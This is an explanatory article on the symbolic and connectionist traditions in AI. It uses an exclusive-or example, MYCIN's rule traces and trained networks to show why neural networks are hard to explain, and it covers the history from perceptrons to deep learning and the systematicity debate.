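# Symbolic and connectionist AI, and the problem of explaining what neural networks do

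## Two ways to build a thinking machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem, diagnosing a disease or holding a conversation. Since the 1950s, researchers have taken two main approaches. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to structured symbols, such as logical sentences. Connectionism uses networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. These networks usually learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are connectionist systems.

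The two schools have argued over two questions. The first is whether a machine or a brain needs symbols and rules inside it to reason, or whether numbers and connections are enough. The second is how to explain what a network does when it behaves intelligently. This is hard in practice, even though an engineer who has the network can read every number in it. A task small enough to work by hand gives some idea why.

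The task is to decide whether exactly one of two statements is true. Logicians call this exclusive-or, or XOR. If the statements are "the front door is open" and "the back door is open", the answer is yes when one door is open and the other shut, and no when both are open or both are shut.

### The task done with rules

Newell and Simon, two founders of the field, gave a classic definition of a symbol in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). A symbol is a physical pattern that can form part of a larger structure, called an expression. A symbolic machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the machine can carry out. In the simplest case, a rule is one of these expressions,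 with the form "if these conditions hold, do this".

Call the two statements A and B. Three rules are enough:

1. If A is true and B is false, answer yes.
2. If A is false and B is true, answer yes.
3. If neither rule 1 nor rule 2 applies, answer no.

Suppose both doors are open. The program tries rule 1 and finds that A is true, as required, but B is not false. It then tries rule 2, which fails at once because A is not false. That leaves rule 3, so the answer is no. A record of these steps, called a trace, can be read as an explanation without any translation, because the rules and the question use the same words. The same rules would work if A and B stood for any other pair of statements.

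Real programs have used this. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections. One of its rules was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale, that it is *Neisseria*. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that the rule served. The doctor could also type HOW to see the grounds for a fact the program had already accepted, which might be another rule or simply "You said so". The paper notes that an explanation can consist of printing the rules if they adequately show why the program acted.

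*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) shows why that "if" matters. It reports what happened when Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule links bacterial meningitis in a patient on corticosteroids to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not justify it, because the people who wrote the rule knew why steroids were linked to those bacteria but had not put the reason in the program. MYCIN also could not justify the order in which it considered hypotheses, which often depended on how the rules were numbered. A trace therefore shows the steps a program took, but not whether they were good steps. Readers don't notice this gap in the example of the two doors because they can supply the justification themselves.

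### The task done with a network

A unit, sometimes called a neuron, receives numbers from other units. It multiplies each number by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the products, and passes on a number of its own, called its activation. Weights can be negative, so activity in one unit can reduce activity in another. In the standard arrangement described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, input units hold the data, output units hold the result, and the units in between are hidden units. Hidden units at the same stage form a hidden layer.

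For the two doors the simplest sort of unit will do: it fires, with activation 1, if its sum reaches a threshold, and otherwise stays at 0. Let x1 be 1 if the front door is open and 0 if it is shut, and let x2 do the same for the back door. A network of such units that connects the inputs straight to the output cannot do this task, so this one has two hidden units, h1 and h2:

- h1 fires if x1 + x2 is at least 0.5.
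- h2 fires if x1 + x2 is at least 1.5.
- The output fires if h1 − h2 is at least 0.5.

Every weight here is 1, except that the connection from h2 to the output has weight −1. These are all the cases there are:

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (yes) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (yes) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (no) |

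When both doors are shut, no unit reaches its threshold, so the output stays off. When one door is open, only h1 fires, and it switches the output on. When both are open, the sum of 2 is enough to fire both hidden units, but their signals cancel and the output stays off.

The units are easy to name. The column for h1 means "at least one" and the column for h2 means "both", so the output means "at least one, and not both". With these names, the network's working is as readable as the trace. But the names come from whoever chose the thresholds and are not part of the network, which consists only of six weights and three thresholds.

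The example also makes networks look easier to understand than they usually are, because each of its hidden units has a neat English name. Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003) describe the general contrast in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*. A symbolic program applies many different explicit rules to symbols that each have their own meaning. In a typical connectionist model, one or a few mathematical rules govern all the units, and meaning belongs to patterns of activation spread over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns.

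### Training, and why the units have no labels

People can set nine numbers by hand, but they use training to set the numbers in larger networks. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed how training works on this same task.

Training begins with small random weights, so at first the answers are worthless. The procedure presents an input, lets the network compute its output o, and compares that with the correct answer, the target t. The error for one example is half the squared difference, ½(t − o)², summed over the output units if there are several. Calculus then gives, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

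change in w = −η × ∂E/∂w

Here E is the error, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training then moves to the next example and goes through the whole set many times.

Hidden units are harder to train because the examples give targets only for the output. Rumelhart and his co-authors showed how to work backwards from the output, computing each hidden unit's error signal from the signals of the units it feeds and the weights on those connections. This method, called backpropagation, needs units whose activation rises along a smooth S-shaped curve. With a sharp threshold, a tiny change in a weight usually leaves a unit's output unchanged and occasionally flips it, so there is no slope to follow. The weights also start at random values because, if they all began equal, the hidden units could receive identical corrections for ever and never come to do different jobs.

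Two networks for exclusive-or each had a single hidden unit and extra connections running straight from the inputs to the output. The first was set by hand. Its hidden unit had a threshold of 1.5, so it switched on only when both inputs were on, and its weight of −2 to the output then switched the output off. The second network was trained, and gave the right answers after 558 sweeps through the four cases. All five of its weights were negative, including −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit. Its hidden unit switched on when neither input was on, which made the network roughly a mirror image of the one set by hand.

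No one specified the "neither" unit. Training only reduces error, so it can produce any set of weights that gives the right outputs, and it leaves no record of what each unit represents. To find out, the researchers had to run the inputs and look at how the units responded. They also trained networks on a longer version of the problem, deciding whether an odd number of inputs was on. The hidden units in the solutions counted inputs, with one unit for "one or more", the next for "two or more", and so on, and their weights to the output alternated between positive and negative. With two inputs, this is the door network above. In the trained example printed in the paper, however, the units counted the inputs that were off.

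Looking inside a network can also turn up too many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or and then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 different sub-networks that each did the whole task perfectly. For each sub-network, they counted the ways to interpret its units as logic gates (such as "and" or "or") that fitted the activations, and found about 536 on average. The network has much more capacity than such a simple task needs, and the number of interpretations fell when the team trained networks on several tasks at once. The figures may not hold for large models, but the result is evidence against the idea that a trained unit has one true label that a careful observer could find.

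### From nine numbers to billions

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests. To write a reply, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the solutions such a network finds take the form of billions of weighted connections, and that no programmer specified the procedures these connections carry out. In their words, computer scientists "have created systems that they do not understand".

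Large networks are harder to explain partly because nobody can list every possible input, as one can for two doors. Their units are also harder to interpret than h1 and h2, partly because a network can store more properties of its input than it has units, so each property can't have its own unit.

### Marr's levels of analysis

There are different kinds of explanation one might want of a neural network. The neuroscientist David Marr, writing about vision in 1982, distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and representations the system uses to solve it. The implementation level concerns how that procedure is physically carried out.

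Marr used bird flight as a comparison. Nobody could understand it by studying only feathers, because a feather's structure makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Ku and colleagues apply all three levels to the example. Aerodynamics defines the problem, patterns of flapping and soaring are the procedures different species use to solve it, and muscles, bones and feathers are the implementation.

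In the doors example, the three rules and the network are the same at the computational level, since both give the right answer in all four cases. Their algorithms differ, because the rules check for two specific combinations, while the network counts open doors and compares the count with two thresholds. Either could run on a laptop or be worked out with pencil and paper.

With networks the lower two levels are harder to separate, as Ku and colleagues acknowledge, because the weights could count as part of the procedure or as part of the machinery that runs it. In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) argues that a computer has many layers, from logic gates through machine code to the accounting task it performs, and that there is no reason to expect exactly three. He instead treats Marr's levels as three kinds of question that one can ask about any layer: what its parts do for the whole,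 how the procedure runs, and what carries out its basic steps. On this reading, a researcher can ask the same questions about a single unit, a group of units or an entire network.

An explanation at the top level can account for some of a model's behavior without examining its internals. Ku and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder, but the model was trained to predict likely text, and 30 presumably appears in text more often than 29. That accounts for the pattern of errors, and the researchers had predicted an effect of this kind from the training objective alone. Explaining how the model counts, when it does, requires understanding its algorithm, and progress on that has been slower. *Understanding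 Large Language Models* (2026), which surveys work on the algorithmic and implementation levels, concludes that this work still falls far short of explaining everything these models do.

The door example also shows why the argument about rules is so hard to settle from outside. The rule list and the network agree on all four possible cases, so the answers alone are not enough to tell which one produced them. Psychologists have long had this problem with people, and they use reaction times and patterns of error as clues to the procedure a person is using. With an artificial network, a researcher can go further by changing one activation inside it and seeing whether the answer changes.

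## How the two schools rose, fell and changed places

In 1943, before the name "artificial intelligence" existed, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a simplified model of a nerve cell, the threshold unit used in the door network. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that nerve cells might learn by strengthening the connection between them when one repeatedly activates another. Both ideas influenced cybernetics, a movement that studied how animals and machines steer themselves by measuring their own errors. Symbolic AI arrived in the mid-1950s and dominated the field by the late 1960s, but by the 2010s it had lost that position to neural networks.

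### A learning machine and a new name

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the most famous of the early learning machines, the perceptron. His Mark I had a "retina" of 400 photocells, which fed 512 association units, and these fed eight output units. The wiring from the retina was fixed. The machine learned only by adjusting the weights between the association units and the outputs, which electric motors changed when it gave a wrong answer. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guaranteed that if any setting of those weights solved a task, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections.

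The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the work and publicized it in 1958. The New York Times reported that the finished machine would "perceive, recognize and identify its surroundings without human training or control". Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

Meanwhile Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written the Logic Theorist (1956), a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. John McCarthy, who organized a summer meeting at Dartmouth College that year with Marvin Minsky and others, chose the name "artificial intelligence". He later wrote that he wanted to avoid association with cybernetics and its leading figure, Norbert Wiener. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, in their history of the two schools, *Neurons spike back* (2018), interpret the name as a move against connectionism from the start. But the name came to exclude neural networks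 only later. Minsky had built one as a student, and the funding proposal for Dartmouth listed "neuron nets" among its topics, as the historian Thomas Haigh notes in his Communications of the ACM column *Between the Booms* (2024).

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky and Rosenblatt had gone to the same high school, and their arguments at conferences around 1960 drew spectators. In 1963 the mathematician Seymour Papert joined Minsky at MIT, and the two tried to determine exactly what perceptrons could and could not do. They published their book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

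A common summary, which Cardon and colleagues repeat, is that the book showed neural networks to be incapable of exclusive-or. This is too loose. A review article had already explained in 1961 that exclusive-or needs an intermediate unit. Minsky and Papert studied a machine that did have intermediate units, with fixed wiring like Rosenblatt's. It answers yes to a picture X when

w₁φ₁(X) + w₂φ₂(X) + … > θ

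Each φ is an association unit, a fixed test of some points on the retina that gives 1 or 0. Training changes only the weights w, so people call this a single-layer machine. If a φ could test the whole retina, that one unit could do any task alone. Minsky and Papert thought parallel computation was interesting only if each unit handled a small piece of the picture. They therefore asked how many points the unit with the most inputs needs, and called this number the order.

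One of their theorems concerns parity, the question of whether an odd number of points is on. On a retina of n points, at least one unit must look at all n. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose no unit looks at more than k points.
2. Parity depends on how many points are on and not on which ones. One can therefore average the machine over every rearrangement of the retina without spoiling its answers.
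3. After averaging, the weighted sum depends only on m, the number of points that are on, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
4. To give the right answers, this polynomial must be low at m = 0, high at m = 1, low at m = 2, and so on up to n. It crosses the threshold n times, which takes a polynomial of degree at least n. So k can't be smaller than n.

With two points this is exclusive-or, and a straight line can't be low at 0, high at 1 and low again at 2. The door network is consistent with the theorem because both of its hidden units take input from both doors.

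Another theorem shows that the order needed to decide connectedness, whether the points that are on form a single figure, grows without limit as the retina grows. On a 100 by 100 grid, some units would need input from many hundreds of points. The argument is easiest to follow for a machine whose units each cover only a small circle. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. Each change alone must raise the weighted sum above the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so when both change, the increases add up and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. The correct answers for the original figure, the two single changes and the double change are no, yes, yes and no, the same pattern as exclusive-or.

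Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary serial program solves both problems easily. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't solve them at a glance either. Nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and see whether it has an odd number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception.

The book contains no such theorem about machines that also train their intermediate layers. Minsky and Papert offered "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", called the question an important research problem, and allowed that someone might yet find a powerful learning theorem. They were less guarded in a 1971 report to funders, where they said they believed that a machine whose intermediate units were themselves perceptrons could "do little more than can a low order perceptron". This conjecture turned out to be wrong, although the theorems still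 hold. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained networks that learned parity, using hidden units connected to every input.

### How a limited result became a verdict

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran wanted to know how people came to treat these theorems as a verdict on neural networks in general. For his thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he interviewed researchers from both sides and two of the officials who had handled the Navy's money.

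He found that two of the three main American neural network groups had stopped before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group had moved on to adaptive filters and antennas, where its methods worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding in 1966 and turned to Shakey, a robot controlled by symbolic programs. Like Rosenblatt, both groups had been held up because nobody had a good way to train the layers before the last one. Rosenblatt kept working on Tobermory, a machine he hoped would see, hear and speak, until he died in a boating accident in 1971. Minsky's objections had been circulating since the late 1950s and did some of their damage before 1969, so the book only completed a decline that was already under way.

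Papert recalled in 1988 that he and Minsky wrote *Perceptrons* partly because they saw funding and research effort going into misleading attempts to apply connectionist methods. A lack of money also limited what Rosenblatt could do in reply. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research (ONR), told Olazaran that ONR grants ran to $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never got money on that scale. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt did not promise a large practical payoff, and was certain that the trouble began well before the book. Cardon and colleagues cite a figure that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money from ARPA and the Air Force between 1964 and 1974.

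In a later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the official reading of the book, that neural networks had reached a dead end, was a product of the symbolic school's rise and helped to legitimize it. Newell and Simon's 1976 paper, for example, listed the "absence of specific competing hypotheses" among the evidence for their hypothesis that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. Minsky said in a 1981 profile that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those". By 1988, when neural networks were back in fashion, Papert was complaining that the field had misused the book as proof that they were universally bad.

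Olazaran's sequence of events is convincing, although many of his witnesses were speaking twenty years later, when they knew that networks had made a comeback. But his theory goes further than his evidence. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, he holds that one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, and so can't explain why it ended that way. Social pressure can explain why so many people treated an open problem as closed, but it doesn't explain why the problem was so hard. Rosenblatt himself had included training the earlier layers in a list of fifteen unsolved problems he published in 1962. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at ONR, doubted that more money would have done much good, because the hardware did not exist.

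### Expert systems as an industry

Histories of AI often put a first "AI winter" in the early 1970s. Cardon and colleagues, for example, cite the loss of military funding for Shakey and a harsh British report by James Lighthill in 1973. Haigh disagrees in his column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023). Some projects lost funding, but the research community grew steadily through the decade.

Symbolic programs did change, however. The early ones had reasoned about games, geometry or a table of toy blocks. In 1967 Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, told Newell and Simon that chess and logic were "toy problems". He wanted programs with a great deal of knowledge about one narrow job. His group at Stanford produced MYCIN and Emycin, which was MYCIN's reasoning machinery with the medical rules removed so that rules on another subject could be added. Specialists called knowledge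 engineers interviewed experts, turned what they heard into rules, and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced it back through the chain of rules and asked the expert what to change.

Haigh describes the boom that followed in another column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). The boom's showpiece was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into working configurations. XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Startups sold software for building expert systems, and two companies from MIT sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Governments joined in after Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project in 1981. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, and ARPA, by then renamed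 DARPA, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.

The market collapsed at the end of the decade, mainly because expert systems were expensive to maintain. Companies had bought them to replace scarce experts, but had to hire specialists, who were also scarce, to update the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems, which few firms could afford. Lisp workstations also had to compete with cheap personal computers. DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987.

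Rules remained useful. Programmers went on automating business decisions with them in the 1990s, under the name "business logic", and rules became central to network security. But the plan to capture expertise with little effort by writing it down failed, because every new rule had to fit with the old ones and somebody had to keep them all up to date.

### Backpropagation, the lean years and 2012

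Textbooks of the boom years hardly mentioned neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. But a group of psychologists, biologists, physicists and computer scientists had been working on them since a meeting in La Jolla, California, in 1979. In 1986 the group published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing*. According to Cardon and colleagues, it chose this title because "connectionism" had a bad reputation. Backpropagation became widely known in the same year, although Seppo Linnainmaa (1970), Paul Werbos (1974) and Yann LeCun (1985) had already described versions of it. At Bell Labs, LeCun used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten zip codes, using a set of 9,298 digits, and by 1996 check-reading machines were using the technology.

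The revival ended around 1995, and until about 2007 neural network researchers had trouble getting funding or publishing papers. The main alternative to neural networks was the support-vector machine, a statistical method that did very well on small data sets and had better mathematics behind it. Training a support-vector machine is a convex problem, meaning that the error has a single lowest level, so a procedure that keeps going downhill will reach it. A neural network's error can have many separate low points, and training may stop at a poor one. Reviewers kept raising this objection. In 2007, after a leading conference had rejected their papers, the network researchers held their own meeting at a nearby hotel. In a talk there called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun argued that if networks worked better in practice, the fault lay with the theory.

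More data and faster hardware settled the matter in favor of neural networks. In 2009 researchers found that graphics processors could train a network up to 70 times faster. ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures released the same year, led to an annual contest with 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep (many-layered) network and beat the other teams by about ten percentage points. One vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that somebody asked LeCun whether these models were really different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun said they were exactly the same.

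Speech recognition, translation and other fields soon followed. An important step for language was turning words into numbers that a network could use. Word2vec (2013) gives each word a list of several hundred numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so "apartment" and "house" get similar lists. Large language models also represent words as learned lists of numbers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, these models became what most people mean by AI.

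### What the citations show

Cardon and colleagues also tried to measure the contest between the two schools, using Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and identified the 100 authors cited most often in them. They linked two authors when the same publications regularly cited both. A clustering algorithm then split the network into two communities, one with Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, and the other with Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton.

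For the chronology, they built two larger collections by keyword. The symbolic one has 65,522 publications with terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Lisp". The connectionist one has 106,278 with terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning". They compared how often each collection cites work from each period between 1935 and 2005. Connectionist work leads in the early years of cybernetics, symbolic work from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work again from the mid-1990s.

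That last date looks odd, because it falls at the start of the lean years. This is probably because the curve measures influence in hindsight. A neural network paper that hardly anyone read in 1997 counts heavily if thousands of authors cited it after 2012. The data run to February 2018, in the middle of the deep learning boom, so they are likely to overstate how influential connectionist work was in earlier years.

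The curve also doesn't show who was using the name "AI", since neither keyword search includes it, so the historical record is better evidence for that. From the mid-1960s, the symbolic school was almost alone in using the name. The name lost its value when expert systems failed, and by 2010 English-language books used it less than a third as often as at its peak in the 1980s, according to the Google counts that Haigh reports. Neural network researchers mostly called their work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" in those years, and adopted the name "AI" only after their approach had prevailed. The statistician Michael Jordan remarked in 2018 that Wiener's program had come to dominate under McCarthy's term.

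### Were there really two camps?

Papert thought the usual history was a fairy tale, and his essay *One AI or Many?* retells it as the story of two sisters, one natural and one artificial, born to the science of cybernetics. Ashok Goel, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech and a former editor of AI Magazine, makes a more detailed complaint in a column from the early 2020s. He argues that the symbolic school is really committed to using knowledge and the connectionist school to learning from data with little prior knowledge, rather than to symbols and connections themselves, and that each attacks a caricature of the other. The same network can look like pure learning to a connectionist and like clever built-in knowledge to a symbolist, because people designed its structure to suit the task. He adds that most of the arguments repeat those of the 1980s.

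This is a fair criticism of the labels, but it replaces one pair of camps with another. A bigger difficulty, raised in Haigh's history, is that a lot of important work belonged to neither side. In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM worked on speech recognition by counting how often one word follows another in a large collection of text. The group used no neural network and hardly any linguistics, and IBM did not call the work AI. Today's language models are trained on the same kind of task. In the 1980s Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which connect statements that people can read, as a symbolic program does, but also attach probabilities to the statements and update those probabilities as evidence comes in. Cardon and colleagues' keywords have no category for a third tradition of this kind. Even their clusters depend on who gets cited together, not on what people believed, so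 Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two of the best-known critics of symbolic AI, are on the symbolic side.

The story of two camps leaves out much of the statistics that modern AI depends on, so it works better as a history of the quarrel than of the methods. People did see themselves as belonging to one school or the other, and they competed for the same money and the same name. They also disagreed about whether thinking requires explicit symbols.

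Engineers have been less strict about keeping the two approaches separate. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, used neural networks to judge positions and a conventional tree search to look ahead. In 2026 the leading AI systems are neural networks, but they routinely write code for ordinary computers to run, and mathematicians use software to check their proofs line by line.

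## The symbolic view: thinking is the manipulation of structured symbols

On the symbolic view, thinking works much like the three rules for the doors. A mind holds expressions made of symbols and reasons by changing them according to how the symbols fit together. Newell and Simon argued for this view in 1976 from what programs and people could do. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) from a pattern in what people can think. Symbolic programs also promised the practical advantage of reasoning that people could read.

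### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon used the name "physical symbol system" for any machine that produces and changes expressions in the way they had defined. "Physical" means that the system obeys the laws of physics and that engineers can build one. They also required that a symbol can stand for any expression, that the system can create and modify expressions freely, that each expression lasts until the system changes or deletes it, and that the system can hold a practically unlimited number of them. An ordinary computer running Lisp comes very close to this description.

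Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". "Sufficient" here means that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organized to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Their standard for general intelligence was the range of things people can do, so the hypothesis is about human minds as well as machines.

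Newell and Simon knew of no way to prove the physical symbol system hypothesis by logic, and said it could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which is also short and qualitative, and from which doctors learned what kind of cause to look for. The evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence came from programs. Chess programs, for example, had gone from making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years. Psychology provided the evidence that symbol systems are necessary. Researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote programs that reproduced the steps. Many of the ideas in the General Problem Solver, an early program that kept its general method separate from the facts of any one task, came from these records.

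Newell and Simon also used the hypothesis to answer an old puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, in which Meno asks how anyone can search for something without already knowing what it is. They replied that having a problem means having a test for a solution and a way to generate candidates. A chess player can recognize checkmate without knowing how to force it. No real system has time to try every candidate, so intelligence consists largely in generating the promising ones early.

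The evidence from psychology was the weaker part of the case. Talking through a logic puzzle is the kind of thinking most likely to look like symbol manipulation, and it reveals little about how the same person recognizes a face. Language models now make it harder to judge the claim that intelligence requires a physical symbol system. They run on digital computers, which are physical symbol systems, but the symbols in the computer's program stand for weights and activations, not for the people and places in the conversation. If those symbols were enough to satisfy the hypothesis, it would be almost trivial, because it would cover anything a computer can simulate. Newell and Simon were making a more specific claim about how intelligent systems are organized. To test it on a language model, researchers have to find out whether anything inside the network works as a symbol for what the model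 is talking about.

### Thoughts with parts

Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a psychologist, began by noting that both schools agree minds represent the world. The schools disagree about whether these representations have parts with their own meanings.

To infer "A" from "A and B", a symbolic machine might use a procedure that writes P whenever it finds an expression of the form P&Q on its tape. The expression A&B contains the expression A, and the procedure works for any P and Q, however long they are. A simple network could make the same inference with one node for "A and B" that excites another node for "A". But the node for "A and B" does not contain the node for "A". Its label is there for human readers, and changing it would not affect what the network does. Replacing each node with a pattern of activity over many units would not by itself make one representation contain the other,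 because the parts of a pattern need not mean anything on their own.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a model "Classical" if its representations have meaningful parts and its processes respond to the way those parts are put together. They mean this literally: the parts must correspond to physical structures in the brain that cause behavior. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Thought also seems to be productive, meaning that apart from limits of memory and time, there is no end to the thoughts a person could have.
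2. Representations with reusable parts explain both facts. The same parts make up both thoughts about John and the girl, and a finite stock of parts can form endlessly many combinations.
3. Nothing in the general design of a network requires reusable parts. A network can represent one of the two thoughts and not the other.
4. So the mind is a symbol system at the level at which it represents the world, even if the brain is a network at some lower level.

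Connectionists disputed productivity. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the *Parallel Distributed Processing* group, pointed out that people get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory. People easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also has clauses inside clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language to knowing how to add, because pencil and paper improve performance without changing what the person knows. They accepted that a connectionist could refuse to talk about unlimited abilities that nobody ever uses, and they relied mainly on systematicity.

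Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A traveler could memorize the English for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other, because they know the grammar. Vocabulary is different, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help them understand "deciduous conifer". If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, thought must be systematic too. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals. They bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn the reverse, but they cited no experiment that tested this.

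The parts also have to keep roughly the same meaning from one thought to the next, which is the principle of compositionality. "Brown" means the same in "brown cow" and "brown dog", while the idiom "kicked the bucket" is an exception that people have to learn separately. Reasoning depends on this consistency. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something slightly different in each sentence, the conclusion might not follow.

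### Why a complete list does not explain itself

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the argument with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is Ann, b is Bill and R is "sees", these mean "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill". Suppose that every mind that speaks the language has exactly these four sentences.

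One theory is that each mind contains a list of the four sentences. This predicts the behavior correctly, and a list may even be the most efficient way to store such a small language. But as Fodor and Pylyshyn write, "lists, qua lists, have no structure", so any other list would have been just as possible. Four sentences can form 15 different lists, not counting the empty one, and the theory doesn't explain why nobody has only aRa, aRb and bRb.

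The other theory is that each mind has some names and a rule that a sentence is a name, then R, then a name. The rule gives all four sentences to a mind with both names, a and b, and only aRa or bRb to a mind with one. So the theory allows three of the 15 collections and excludes the other twelve, including every collection missing just one sentence. It also predicts that when a mind learns a third name, c, the rule immediately gives nine sentences, whereas the list needs five new entries.

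A connectionist could build only networks that have a node for bRa whenever they have one for aRb. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this describes the pattern without explaining it. They argued that something must ensure that nature produces only minds with this pattern, and the only mechanism they knew of was a symbol system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network can behave systematically. A conventional computer is itself a network of elements that switch on and off at thresholds, and it runs symbolic programs. The brain could also be a network that manipulates symbols, and they had no objection to connectionism as a theory of how it does so. The network would then explain how the brain runs its symbol system, and the symbol system would explain why thought is systematic. Experiments in which a trained network combines words correctly in new ways can therefore help show whether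 networks behave systematically, but they do not by themselves show why.

Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge a weak point in the argument, which is that symbol systems can have gaps too. Someone could write a rule that allows only a before R, which gives aRa and aRb but not bRa. They answer that this takes a more complicated set of rules, which would need its own justification, so symbol systems are systematic "by default". That is plausible, but the argument then only compares which theory needs fewer extra assumptions and no longer proves that minds must be symbolic. Connectionists could meet the challenge by finding a kind of network, or a way of training one, that also produces systematic thought by default. Paul Smolensky, who rejected Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion, agreed that this would take considerable ingenuity.

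### What MYCIN could explain

If thinking is symbol manipulation, a program that thinks should be able to report its own steps. MYCIN, a medical program, did this well. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught an infection in the hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established, including that the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and then gives the rule it is trying: if the patient did not catch the infection in the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints the rule that uses the category to work out the organism's identity. The doctor can also type HOW to see the basis for an earlier conclusion.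 For the conclusion that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites the rule it used and the strength of the evidence.

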